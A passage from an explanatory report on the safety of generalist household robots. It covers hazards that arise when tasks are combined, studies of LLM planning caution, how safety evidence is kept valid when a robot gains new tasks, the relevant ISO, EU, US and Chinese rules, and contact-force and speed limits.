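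In the second thought experiment, a robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth, and another request interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, and its appearance does not show whether any paint is left. According to Tsai and colleagues, the robot should finish cleaning the cloth and check it, or take one known to be clean. A "cleaned" entry in its task record is not enough, because a robot can log a step without achieving it.

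The cloth is a harder case than the lamp in one respect, because a better camera angle could reveal the cord but no view of the folded cloth reveals the paint. The robot must either remember reliably what happened or unfold the cloth and look. Tsai and colleagues propose a test in which the final scene is always the same and only the history differs. In one version the robot has verified that the cloth is clean, in another it was interrupted before it could check, and in a third it has only the entry in the record. The testers then measure how much paint ends up on a piece of white fabric. They can also add a second, similar cloth to see whether the robot is still cautious about the right one.

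Paint on a chair is a minor harm, but the same kind of sequence can be dangerous. A robot might wipe the sink with bleach and later use the same wet cloth with a cleaner that contains ammonia. Each task would pass a test that started with a fresh cloth. Sinha and colleagues mention a container whose lid comes loose early in a task, which makes some grips unsafe later. For a robot carrying hot tea, a loose lid that looks closed may be worse than no lid, because the robot will move as if the tea cannot spill.

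Tsai and colleagues therefore want testers to compare runs that start in a clean scene with runs that start in the scene the previous task left behind. With 20 tasks, testing each once from a clean scene takes 20 runs, while testing each ordered pair of different tasks once takes 380.

### Why the growth may be slower than the count

Tasks share many actions and causes of hazards, which the count ignores. Farag and colleagues need only 13 basic actions, such as picking up, placing, pouring and wiping, for all 18 of their tasks, and 41 causes of hazards for the whole benchmark. *SafeCasa* (2026) similarly reports that most unsafe runs of GR00T N1.5, a robot model trained on simulated household tasks, were drops or collisions. If a maker develops a grip that rarely slips, every chore that involves carrying becomes safer, and the maker does not have to start again for each pair.

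This is a good reason to expect safety work to grow more slowly than the number of pairs. But failures of the same skill can have different consequences in different tasks. *SafeCasa* would put dropping a towel in the same category as dropping a pan of hot oil, though only the second is dangerous. The list of failures may also be short partly because it came from an analysis of movements. An observer can see drops and collisions while the robot is moving, but such an analysis is unlikely to turn up expired milk or a stove left on.

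A maker can establish one limit on the arm's force and apply it to many tasks, such as carrying a cushion or loading the dishwasher, as long as only the bare arm touches people. Suppose the limit is 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. Spread over 20 square centimetres of padded hand, that force produces a pressure of 10 kilopascals. Through a knife tip of one square millimetre, it produces 2,000 times that pressure. If the maker adds chopping vegetables to the robot's tasks, the old limit therefore no longer gives the same protection.

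Other hazards, such as a tilted mug of tea or the lamp, need hardly any force. Lifting a one-kilogram lamp takes about 10 newtons, while a push of about 6 newtons might slide a full 1.5-kilogram pitcher across a smooth table. A simple force limit low enough to keep the pitcher from sliding would also prevent the robot from lifting the lamp.

The most promising objection is that better models may generalise caution as well as skill. A model that has read about the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia does not need a separate rule for every room, and might handle a new chore as sensibly as a careful person would. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, offer evidence for and against this. They gave 23 language models planning tasks such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the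 table and shutting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but only the second is safe. The models had to infer the dangers without being given a list.

Zhang and colleagues measured two abilities separately. Feasibility (F) is how often the plan achieves its goal. Safety intention (SI) is how often the model avoids the danger, even if the plan would not work. The share of tasks that a model completed safely (S) was very close to the product of the two:

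S ≈ F × SI

Among 18 open-source models, feasibility ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent and improved strongly with size, but safety intention stayed between 38 and 57 percent. In the Llama family, increasing the number of parameters more than 100-fold raised feasibility from 0.5 to 52.5 percent but safety intention only from 41 to 52 percent. By the formula, the share of safely completed tasks rises from about 0.2 to 27 percent, almost entirely because more of the larger model's plans work. That share alone therefore exaggerates how much more careful the larger model is.

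Three proprietary reasoning models did much better, with safety intention between 71 and 81 percent. Caution can evidently improve, although Zhang and colleagues could not tell which part of those models' training caused the improvement. GPT-5 did best of the three, and stronger models have appeared since, so the current figure is probably higher. Farag and colleagues also found that prompting helps. Gemini 3 Pro initially produced plans that were both successful and safe in 36 percent of tasks. This rose to 78 percent after it received general guidelines and examples of safe plans and reviewed its own plan.

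The same model recognised 99 percent of unsafe actions when shown them one at a time, so it could recognise more hazards than it avoided over a whole chore. It also had a complete and correct description of every room, which no household robot will have. Luo and colleagues tested robot models that control an arm directly and found that a reminder to be safe helped very little, so safe planning does not guarantee that the arm will move safely.

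Tsai and colleagues also reply that greater skill does not ensure safety when a robot reaches the limit of what it can do. If a robot gets better at delivering tea, that is not evidence that it will put the mug down safely when it cannot deliver it. Owners are also likely to give a more capable robot more dangerous work, so the robot may become more careful on each chore and still meet more hazards in a week. Even if caution does generalise to a new task, the maker has to show that it did.

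### Finding the safety work that a new task invalidates

A maker that adds a task wants to know which of its earlier tests and analyses it can keep. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) explains that a change to a system's design, operation or surroundings can invalidate existing evidence in ways that may not be obvious. The cautious response is to check everything again, which *Towards the adoption of model-based engineering for the development of safety-critical systems* (2021) describes as current industrial practice. After each modification, safety engineers go through all the tables of possible failures and all the fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes) and adapt the affected parts by hand.

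Fraunhofer IESE's *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a way to avoid some of this work when an operating domain grows. Engineers describe the domain as a set of elements, such as kinds of surface or groups of people, and link each element to the safety work that depends on it, such as a requirement or a branch of a fault tree. They also assign the elements to abstract concepts, such as "Humans at Risk", so they can compare domains that have few concrete elements in common. When the domain changes, an algorithm follows the links and lists the elements and requirements that need attention.

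The institute developed the method for vehicles, such as one that carries goods inside a warehouse and will now also use public roads. A household robot's maker could follow the same steps. Suppose the robot is approved to carry one hot drink under the conditions set out earlier, and the maker wants to add "clean the hob". The table shows what the maker might find by following the links.

| Safety work for the hot drink | What cleaning the hob changes | Result |
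|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 0.5 m/s while moving through the home | Nothing | Keep |
| Tests of the grip on a mug with clean fingers | The robot gets grease and detergent on its fingers | Repeat, or make the robot wash and check its fingers |
| Owner's promise that nobody has just mopped the floor | The robot itself may drip water on the route to the sofa | Replace with a check by the robot |
| Thermal camera tested on mugs up to 60 °C | Burners are far hotter, and bare metal can look cooler to the camera than it is | Repeat on hobs |
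| Children behind a closed door for a 16-second trip | The job takes several minutes | Reconsider |
| Fallback of standing still with the mug level | Standing still with a cloth on a hot burner can start a fire | Write a new fallback |
| Putting the mug down on the nearest flat surface | The nearest flat surface may be a warm hob | Add an exclusion |

The shared concepts help with the row about children. A toddler who might walk into the robot and a toddler who might reach for a burner are different hazards, but both fall under "Humans at Risk", so both link back to the same promise to keep the door closed. An owner can easily keep a door closed for 16 seconds but may forget over several minutes.

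Some of these rows concern the hob task alone. Others, like the greasy fingers and the wet floor, affect the hot drink task, which the maker had already approved. That task is unchanged, but the evidence for it no longer holds when the robot has cleaned the hob first. A maker that assessed "clean the hob" only in isolation would miss this.

*Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (2023) lists three questions for a safety analyst to answer after a change: whether it affects safety, whether it calls for new protective measures, and whether the fault trees or the safety case (the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) need an update. For the hob, all three answers are yes, but the speed limit and its tests still apply.

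The method is still young. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the standards, industry reports and research on such domains for automated driving and found that engineers need ways to manage changes to a domain but have few. It also concluded that one description of a domain does not suit every purpose, so a maker may have to keep several and update them all.

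The algorithm can trace a failure only through links that someone has recorded. If the engineers who tested the grip did not record that the fingers were clean, the algorithm cannot connect grease on the hob to a dropped mug. Unusual links, such as a cord around a pitcher, are the least likely to be in the records.

If a robot's learned control uses a single neural network, retraining it to clean hobs also changes the part that carries tea, so every test of the old network becomes suspect. The links would then flag nearly everything that depends on how the robot moves. A maker can reduce this problem by keeping safeguards such as the speed limit outside the network, where retraining does not change them.

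The method also assumes that the maker decides when the domain grows, but an owner can expand it by telling a robot approved only for drinks to "clean the hob". No engineer sees the request before the robot acts on it, so unless the robot refuses chores that nobody has analysed, it will try the new combination for the first time in the owner's kitchen.

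## What standards and laws require of a robot sold for the home

When an owner tells a robot made to serve drinks to clean the hob, the robot leaves the conditions its maker tested. A law or standard could limit what the maker may promise or which tasks the robot may accept. As of late 2026, the rules in Europe, the United States and China mostly leave those limits to the maker, and nobody has published a safety standard specifically for legged generalist robots in the home.

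A standard is a document that experts from companies, test laboratories and public bodies agree on, and following it is usually voluntary. Laws are binding, but they often state only goals and leave the engineering detail to standards. In the EU, if a maker follows a standard that the European Commission has recognised for a particular law, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Makers therefore find it harder to show that a robot is legal when no such standard exists, even though following one would be voluntary.

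### Personal care robots in the 2014 standard

The main safety standard for robots that work near people outside factories is ISO 13482. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers three types in particular. A mobile servant robot travels around and does serving tasks such as handling objects, which would include fetching tea. A physical assistant robot, such as an exoskeleton, adds to a person's abilities. A person carrier robot takes people where they want to go. The standard excludes toys, robots that fly or travel on water, anything faster than 20 km/h, and industrial, medical, military and police robots. None of these exclusions applies to a humanoid that walks around a kitchen.

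The 2014 edition describes where a robot may act by means of several spaces:

- The maximum space is everything the robot's moving parts and its load can sweep through. For a mobile robot, it can extend to the physical boundaries of the area it can travel in.
- The restricted space is the part of it that the robot cannot leave, for instance because a software limit on its map keeps it out of the nursery.
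- The monitored space is what the available sensors observe, including any fixed to the walls.
- In the safeguarded space, detecting a person makes the robot do something protective, such as slow down or change course.
- In the protective stop space, it makes the robot stop in an orderly way.

These spaces can change shape as the robot moves, and they let engineers specify precisely what should happen when someone walks in. But they cover only part of an operating domain. For example, when a toddler is one metre away, the spaces are the same whether the robot is holding a cushion or a pan of soup, unless the maker has made them depend on the load.

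The standard also requires makers to look for hazards that an analysis of geometry would miss. They have to consider the "uncertainty of autonomous decisions made by the robot" and what could happen if a decision is wrong. They must also consider uncertainty about the objects a servant robot handles, differences in users' knowledge and physical condition, and unexpected movements by people or animals. One of ISO's examples is something jumping in front of the robot from a higher level, as a cat might from a bookcase.

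A separate clause covers hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. It is about one page long, compared with eight for the clause on hazards due to motion. That balance was perhaps sensible in 2014, when a home robot made few decisions. A robot that interprets any spoken request makes many more, and most of the semantic hazards described so far, such as the blanket on the heater, begin with one of these decisions.

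ISO warned that no "exhaustive and internationally recognized data" existed on pain or injury limits for impacts such as collisions. The research it mentions on pain tolerance involved adults. A footnote adds that makers should consider whether figures from two other standards it relies on, including one about how fast parts of the body approach a machine, suit elderly people and children. A maker that wanted to show that a bump from its robot's arm would not injure a three-year-old had to find and justify its own numbers. ISO hoped that future editions might include more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

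### What the revision changes, and whether it is out

The draft of the second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has a wider scope, covering service robots for personal and professional use, whether stationary, mobile or worn on the body. ISO removed the clauses on robots that carry people, gave wearable robots their own clause, and added requirements for cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. The draft excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that other standards cover.

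The draft applies to robots with "multiple intended uses" if at least one of those uses is in scope, so it can cover generalist robots. A humanoid that fetches drinks, for example, would stay within the standard even if it also vacuumed the floor.

The draft could also weaken protection for pets and property. The 2014 scope includes them where appropriate, and the maker decides which kinds to protect based on the robot's intended use. The draft's scope concentrates on human safety and mentions neither, so the new standard might not cover a robot that injures a pet.

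The status of the revision is unclear. National standards bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025. ISO's page for the draft lists it as in the approval phase. Yet *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, from the testing company Intertek, advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" (EN marks a European standard), as if the new edition already existed.

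The label probably comes from the planned timetable. The catalogue entry for the European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), shows a publication date of 22 March 2026 beside the status "Not Published". The most recent account, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), appeared on 21 September. It summarises a guide, prepared for Robot Magazine, that reviewed five ISO documents relevant to humanoids and other legged robots and found none of them published. The new ISO 13482 was then in final approval. On this evidence, the 2014 edition is still the valid one, although ISO has marked it for revision. A maker that ships robots this winter can design them to the final draft but should not advertise that they conform to a 2026 standard.

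### Lee's criticism of the revision

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the new edition will leave out the hardest part. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that safety is not a property of the machine alone, because the robot changes what people do, which in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next. Suppose a robot is bringing tea to someone on the sofa, who reaches for it. The robot treats the hand as an obstacle and swerves, so the person leans further and knocks the mug. Both reactions were reasonable, and testing the robot in an empty room would not have revealed the problem.

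Lee accepts that ISO 13482 requires makers to identify hazards and assess risks, and that related guidance recognises unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions. But Lee objects that the standard has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise between people and robots. Someone also has to decide whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable. Lee notes that older adults, who are often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

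The contents of the 2024 draft partly support this. Most of the hazards in its general requirements, including those related to autonomous decisions and people's awareness of robots, have a sub-clause on verification and validation, which means checking that the robot meets its specification and suits its intended use. A mandatory annex of about 17 pages also sets performance requirements for safety functions. The revision therefore does include some requirements for testing.

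Lee's narrower point probably still holds, however. The two annexes with example evaluation methods cover braking distance and boarding a lift, and both mainly test the machine. Autonomous decisions again get about one page, including the sub-clause on verification. That page seems very unlikely to contain a usable test of how a robot and a frail 85-year-old react to each other in a narrow hallway.

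The part about enforcement is less convincing, since ISO has no inspectors and cannot order a recall. Enforcement is the job of governments and courts, which can make a standard binding by referring to it.

Standards could also reasonably leave out numerical limits for now. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) explains that a related ISO group, in which the company takes part, wants to define safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them, because overly prescriptive rules could hold back progress in AI-driven control. There may also be little evidence on which to base such limits. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less work on standards and on social and ethical questions.

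But a committee can require a test without setting a pass mark. It could require makers to test a handover with older adults and with people who have never encountered a robot, and to publish how often someone flinched, grabbed or stumbled. After a few years, the committee could use the results to set a limit. Lee's warning about delay seems right in this respect, since assumptions built into thousands of robots will be harder to change than a sentence in a draft.

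### Which standards would cover a legged robot at home

Several other documents have titles that sound relevant. The table shows whether each would apply to a legged generalist robot in a private home.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014, personal care robots | Published, due for replacement | Yes, as a mobile servant robot |
| ISO 13482, second edition, service robots | Final draft at last report | Yes, if one intended use is in scope |
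| IEC 63682, household robots | Draft | Apparently, for indoor use |
| UL 3300, service and entertainment robots | In use in North America | Probably, though its title does not mention balance |
| ISO 25874, common safety requirements | Working draft | No, if ISO 13482 covers the robot |
| ISO 25785-1, robots that must balance | In development | No, industrial robots only |
| ISO 10218-1:2025, industrial robots | Published | No |
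| EN IEC 62849:2026, household robot performance | Published | Perhaps, but it is not a safety standard |

IEC 63682 looks the most promising on paper. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) committee responsible for household appliances is developing it. According to VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), it deals with reasonably foreseeable hazards "encountered by all persons" and covers battery-powered robots. Its scope does not require robots to have wheels or legs. In Germany, the period for objections to the draft ended on 15 July 2026.

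The draft belongs to the IEC 60335 series, which mostly deals with one kind of appliance at a time. A laboratory can test a kettle by boiling water in it, because everybody knows what a kettle is for, but there is no equally obvious test programme for a robot that accepts any request.

ISO 25785-1 has the opposite limitation, because it covers balance but not homes. A wheeled robot usually stays upright when its motors stop, but a humanoid may fall on someone nearby, so stopping is not automatically safe. Le Fil Robotique describes the document as the one most likely to cover a humanoid walking in a factory. According to Novanta, work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would mean publication around mid-2028. Makers of home robots could borrow its methods, but a baby, unlike factory staff, cannot be trained to keep clear of a falling robot.

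ISO describes ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, as a set of requirements common to industrial and service robots, but oddly excludes service robots covered by ISO 13482 and industrial robots covered by ISO 10218. The exclusions may only be meant to prevent two standards from applying to the same machine. The standard also excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acid. A kitchen robot raises the question of whether a pan of hot oil counts as such a load.

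The new industrial standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), is clearer because it excludes robots that the public, people of all ages or non-professional adults can get near, with consumer products as an example. A company that shows families a humanoid's industrial certificate is therefore giving them evidence about a different setting.

Performance standards can mislead buyers too. iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026) describes new tests for household robots up to 1.75 metres tall, including tests of obstacle avoidance. The tests let buyers compare how well robots move around, but they require no minimum performance, so a robot that completes every test can comply even if it performs badly.

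Makers can already get other kinds of certificates. At the IFA electronics fair in Berlin in September 2026, the testing company TÜV Rheinland gave the AGIBOT A3 Ultra humanoid certificates for electrical, mechanical and functional safety and for the EU's rules on radio equipment, according to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026). Functional safety means that protective functions, such as an emergency stop, work reliably. These checks are worthwhile, but none of the categories covers mistakes such as serving peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them.

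### European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The French workplace safety institute INRS (2025) lists new requirements for cybersecurity and autonomous mobile machinery among the changes.

Makers of most machines can check conformity themselves and sign a declaration. The regulation's first annex lists exceptions that an outside body must assess. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines that contain such systems. The Agility Effect, a company magazine, gives AI that recognises human beings as an example of the safety functions the new rules cover.

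This rule clearly covers software that detects people and continues to learn in the home, but lawyers could argue that software the maker trains in advance and then freezes no longer evolves, and so falls outside the rule. For built-in systems, the outside assessment also covers only the part that performs the safety function. An assessor might examine how the robot detects a child but not the VLA that decides to pick up the frying pan, even though the VLA may be the source of the danger.

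Another provision comes closer to requiring an operating domain. The control system of an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". A robot approved to carry one hot drink along a known route could meet this condition. For a generalist robot, the maker must first define the task. A definition as broad as "household chores" would exclude almost nothing, while a list of 20 chores would require the robot to refuse any other. The regulation leaves the definition to the maker, who must also assess foreseeable misuse.

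The EU's Machinery Regulation may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use to the extent that the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A humanoid with Wi-Fi that washes dishes is arguably a household appliance, though makers rarely describe such robots that way. If authorities accepted that argument, the robot would have to meet the safety goals in the radio rules but not the Machinery Regulation's clause about its defined task. The draft of ISO 13482 has an annex linking it to the regulation, which suggests that its writers expect the regulation to cover at least some service robots.

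Le Fil Robotique also says that conformity depends on what a robot does, not how it looks. The same humanoid may fall under one set of standards on a production line and another as a service robot. The article advises companies to decide where the robot will work, what it will do and who it will meet before they talk to a manufacturer. This is good advice for a factory, but hard for a family buying a generalist robot to follow, because the appeal is not having to decide these things in advance.

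The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain laws, including those on machinery, and needs an outside assessment. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Machinery Regulation keeps its January date, as Le Fil Robotique notes, so makers have to comply with it first. They should also check how much of the AI Act still applies directly to machinery after the amendment.

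The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, governs compensation claims against the maker after an accident. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases they can presume a defect.

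The directive also limits how far a narrow manual can protect a maker from liability. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effects of any ability to learn or gain new features after sale. The directive's introductory text states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If a company advertises a robot as able to do any chore but forbids hot liquids on page 40 of the manual, the family of a child scalded by the robot would have a strong argument against a defence based on the manual.

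### United States

The Consumer Product Safety Commission is responsible for most products that people use at home, but it does not approve them before sale. The commission can set mandatory standards, but the law requires it to rely on a voluntary standard if that standard would reduce the risk enough and companies are likely to follow it. In practice, its powers over a new kind of product matter mostly after sale. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it immediately, and the commission can order a repair, replacement or refund.

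This works best once many robots are in use. In the invented example from earlier, 10,000 robots caused nearly 1,500 scalds a year, or about four a day, which the maker would soon notice. A hundred robots with the same fault would cause about 15 a year, and each family might blame bad luck. The first owners therefore bear much of the risk while the maker learns what the operating domain should have been. Remote updates let a maker correct a fault quickly, but they can also introduce a new one into every home on the same night.

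The Federal Communications Commission does act before sale, but on security grounds. In July 2026, it added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of technologies that pose an unacceptable security risk, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026). New models on the list cannot get the authorisation that companies generally need to import or sell them. The measure covers humanoids and four-legged robots that can collect detailed information about their surroundings. It may keep physically safe foreign robots out of American homes, and it does not address how safely domestic ones perform household tasks.

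UL 3300 fills part of the gap. Intertek lists it among the North American requirements makers should prepare for, and the standard's full title covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. A certificate from a recognised laboratory can reassure shops and insurers, but the maker still tells the laboratory what the robot is for.

### China

In autumn 2026, China's market regulator approved six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects as general rules, perception of the environment, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation, and platforms for testing in simulation.

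They cover the abilities of a generalist robot more closely than most of the documents above, since they treat planning and tasks as separate subjects. The perception standard is only a recommendation. It is meant to harmonise technical requirements and make products easier to compare, and companies such as Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi helped write it. A common way to measure perception would help a safety assessor, who needs to know how often a robot overlooks a glass door, but it would not by itself set an acceptable failure rate for a flat with a toddler.

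None of the six titles is about safety or the home. Another standard on remote operation is open for public comment and may matter for companies whose staff help robots with difficult chores. Manufacturers still decide for themselves which homes and tasks they sell their robots for.

### Does an open-ended robot have an intended use?

Much of this system depends on a robot's intended use. Under the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the application and the intended use, and validation means showing that the robot meets the requirements for a "specific intended use or application". A maker of generalist robots can write a statement of intended use in at least three ways.

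The maker can list the robot's tasks, as in the menu of permitted chores described earlier, and the draft's phrase "multiple intended uses" fits this approach well. But if the list omits cleaning the hob and the robot does it when asked, the maker still has a duty to consider that task, because it could easily have foreseen the request.

A manufacturer can describe a general purpose, as 1X does by limiting NEO to personal, domestic use. This may well count as an intended use legally, but it provides almost no basis for validation, because no finite set of trials could confirm that a robot is safe for domestic use in general.

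Alternatively, it can limit the robot's actions and leave the tasks open. The robot might accept any request as long as it never lifts more than two kilograms, holds a blade, touches anything hotter than 60 °C or uses chemicals. This suits a generalist robot better than a fixed list of permitted tasks, and an assessor can test each limit. These limits will not stop the robot from putting a blanket on a heater, because the blanket is light, cool and soft when the robot picks it up.

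The maker of a generalist robot cannot leave as much to the user's judgement as the maker of a kitchen knife can. People already buy products with no fixed task, and a knife maker does not assess each of the thousands of things a knife can cut. But the person holding the knife decides what to cut and sees whether anyone's fingers are in the way, while a customer pays for a generalist robot to make those decisions.

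Lee would object that any narrow definition defeats the purpose, because a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults is "not really a domestic humanoid at all". Lee is right that a maker should not narrow the definition by excluding some kinds of people, but a maker can limit the tasks. A robot that does five chores around a toddler and refuses the rest would still be useful.

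An open-ended robot can therefore have an intended use in law, but an assessor can test that use only if it has defined limits. None of the standards or laws described here clearly requires the maker of a home robot to publish such limits in a form a buyer could check, or to make the robot refuse requests outside them. The Machinery Regulation's phrase about a defined task could become that requirement if authorities read it strictly and apply it to home robots. Until then, a court may learn more about what the robot is for from its advertising than from its manual.

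## Limits on a robot's motion, force and speed

A maker that cannot list every task can still limit how the robot moves. These limits define a constrained action space, which is the set of movements the robot can make whatever its model outputs. If an arm cannot travel faster than 0.3 metres per second, that limit holds even when the robot mishears a request, its network is badly trained or it is doing a chore nobody anticipated. An assessor can also measure the arm's speed without understanding the network. But such limits do little against semantic hazards.

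Some limits are built into the hardware. An arm with weak motors cannot press hard on anyone, even if its software crashes, but it also cannot lift a full pan of water. Software limits are more flexible because they can slow the arm near a child and let it move faster in an empty room, but they depend on the sensors, computer and code all working. Sunday Robotics' Memo has both kinds of limit.

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, simulated mobile robots with different covers and weights hitting someone's head. A rubber-like cover reduced the peak acceleration of the head by up to 82 percent. A robot's weight made little difference above 20 kilograms, and the risk of injury fell substantially only below 10. For a 30-kilogram humanoid that walks into people, padding therefore seems likely to reduce the risk more than removing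 five kilograms would. Reducing the weight of its arms could make more difference, because an arm can be light enough for each kilogram to affect the risk.

### How fast may a robot be moving when it touches someone?

The usual contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people without a fence. They are meant to keep any contact below the point where pain begins. ISO has since copied them unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). Neither document covers homes, but makers of home robots have few other figures to start from.

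The calculation treats the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring with stiffness k. It has four steps:

1. The spring is most compressed when robot and body part move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed as m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
2. The kinetic energy that has disappeared by then is ½ m v², where m = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is the reduced mass of the pair. All of it is now in the spring.
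3. A spring that pushes back with force F holds the energy F² / 2k.
4. Setting the two energies equal, with F as the largest permitted force, gives the highest permitted contact speed:

v = F / √(k m)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the ISO/TS 15066 values for the chest as a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kilograms. The specification doubles the force limit for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull and face. It estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of whatever it carries.

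Suppose an arm with nine kilograms of moving parts holds a half-kilogram mug of tea. Its effective mass is 5 kilograms, so the reduced mass is 5 × 40 / 45, or about 4.4 kilograms. For a brief bump, the permitted speed is 280 / √(25,000 × 4.44), or 0.84 metres per second. If the arm might keep pressing, the force limit is 140 newtons and the permitted speed drops to 0.42 metres per second.

If a 30-kilogram humanoid walks into someone and the calculation includes its whole mass, the limit for a brief bump is 0.43 metres per second. That is less than the 0.5 allowed in the example domain for carrying tea, and less than a third of NEO's walking speed of 1.4. The limit applies to the robot's speed relative to the person, so if the person leans toward the robot, it has to move more slowly to stay within the limit.

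Lighter arms are allowed to move faster. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose control software that makes an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter than it is. This could save time, but the arm regains its full effective mass if the software fails.

The calculation becomes less reliable when a body part cannot move away. For a hand in open air, the same 5-kilogram arm may move at 1.4 metres per second, because the hand is light and the arm knocks it aside. If the hand is flat against the kitchen counter, it cannot recoil, so the calculation should use the arm's full 5 kilograms. The permitted speed is then 0.23 metres per second under the lower force limit for lasting contact. ISO's method applies the same lower limit but still uses the hand's small mass, which gives 0.70 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues conclude that ISO may underestimate the risk in such cases. Experts can also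 disagree about which rule applies. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how people interpret the specification, describes four ways to assess a short impact on a body part that cannot move.

### Children, frail people and knives

The force limits come partly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call most of the limits preliminary because those that don't come from the Mainz study rely on unverified data from the literature. They tested 112 people, using a pendulum for impacts and a slow press for pinching, and found that men and women have different pain thresholds in some parts of the body. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve the same tests on toddlers.

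Putting a child's weight into the formula makes the speed limit less protective. If a 15-kilogram child replaces the 40-kilogram adult chest and the other values stay the same, the limit for the walking humanoid rises from 0.43 to 0.56 metres per second. The formula allows more speed because a lighter body is easier to push away, but it does not account for the child hitting the floor.

When a robot knocks someone over, the fall may do more harm than the collision. Paez-Granados and Billard drove a robot into crash-test dummies at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 metres per second. At the two lower speeds, the impact posed no significant risk of serious injury to the child dummy's head or chest. But hitting the ground would probably have caused a serious head injury in 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy, and in 1 of the 3 trials in which the adult dummy fell. A real person may be hurt less because, unlike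 a dummy, they can try to break their fall, but this may not help a frail person much.

Their simulation also suggests that a robot could give a child under 18 kilograms a concussion by hitting the head at only 0.15 metres per second. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the crash tests produced a very low head-injury score even at one metre per second. However, those tests could not assess injuries inside the head.

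Children are also shorter, so an arm at the height of an adult's thigh may be level with a toddler's face. By the adult figures, the 5-kilogram arm is allowed to touch a thigh at up to 0.91 metres per second but a face at only 0.16. The crash study estimates that the risk of a broken shin is 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times for women of that age. At one metre per second, the risk for the adult dummy was 7.7 percent, so an older woman's might be around 15 percent.

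The model does not cover knives. Zanella and colleagues note that the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, and that the tables assume an area of at most one square centimetre. If the rule held for a knife tip of one square millimetre, the chest limit of 0.84 metres per second would fall to about 8 millimetres per second, and a 60-centimetre reach would take more than a minute. Even that limit would mean little, because the data describe pain from blunt pressure and a blade can cut as it slides. Behrens and colleagues point out that ISO does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of such a robot. A robot that chops vegetables needs other protection, such as putting the knife down when someone comes close.

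### Safety filters

A contact limit sets how fast the robot may be moving when it touches someone. To avoid contact altogether, makers can use a safety filter, which checks each movement command from the model and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot within its limits. A common type of filter uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the robot is safe and falls to zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

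In one dimension, the barrier function can be the gap d between robot and person, minus the smallest acceptable gap d₀. The filter lets this quantity shrink only in proportion to its size, so the robot has to slow down as it gets closer. If the person stands still, the speed toward them must satisfy

v ≤ a (d − d₀)

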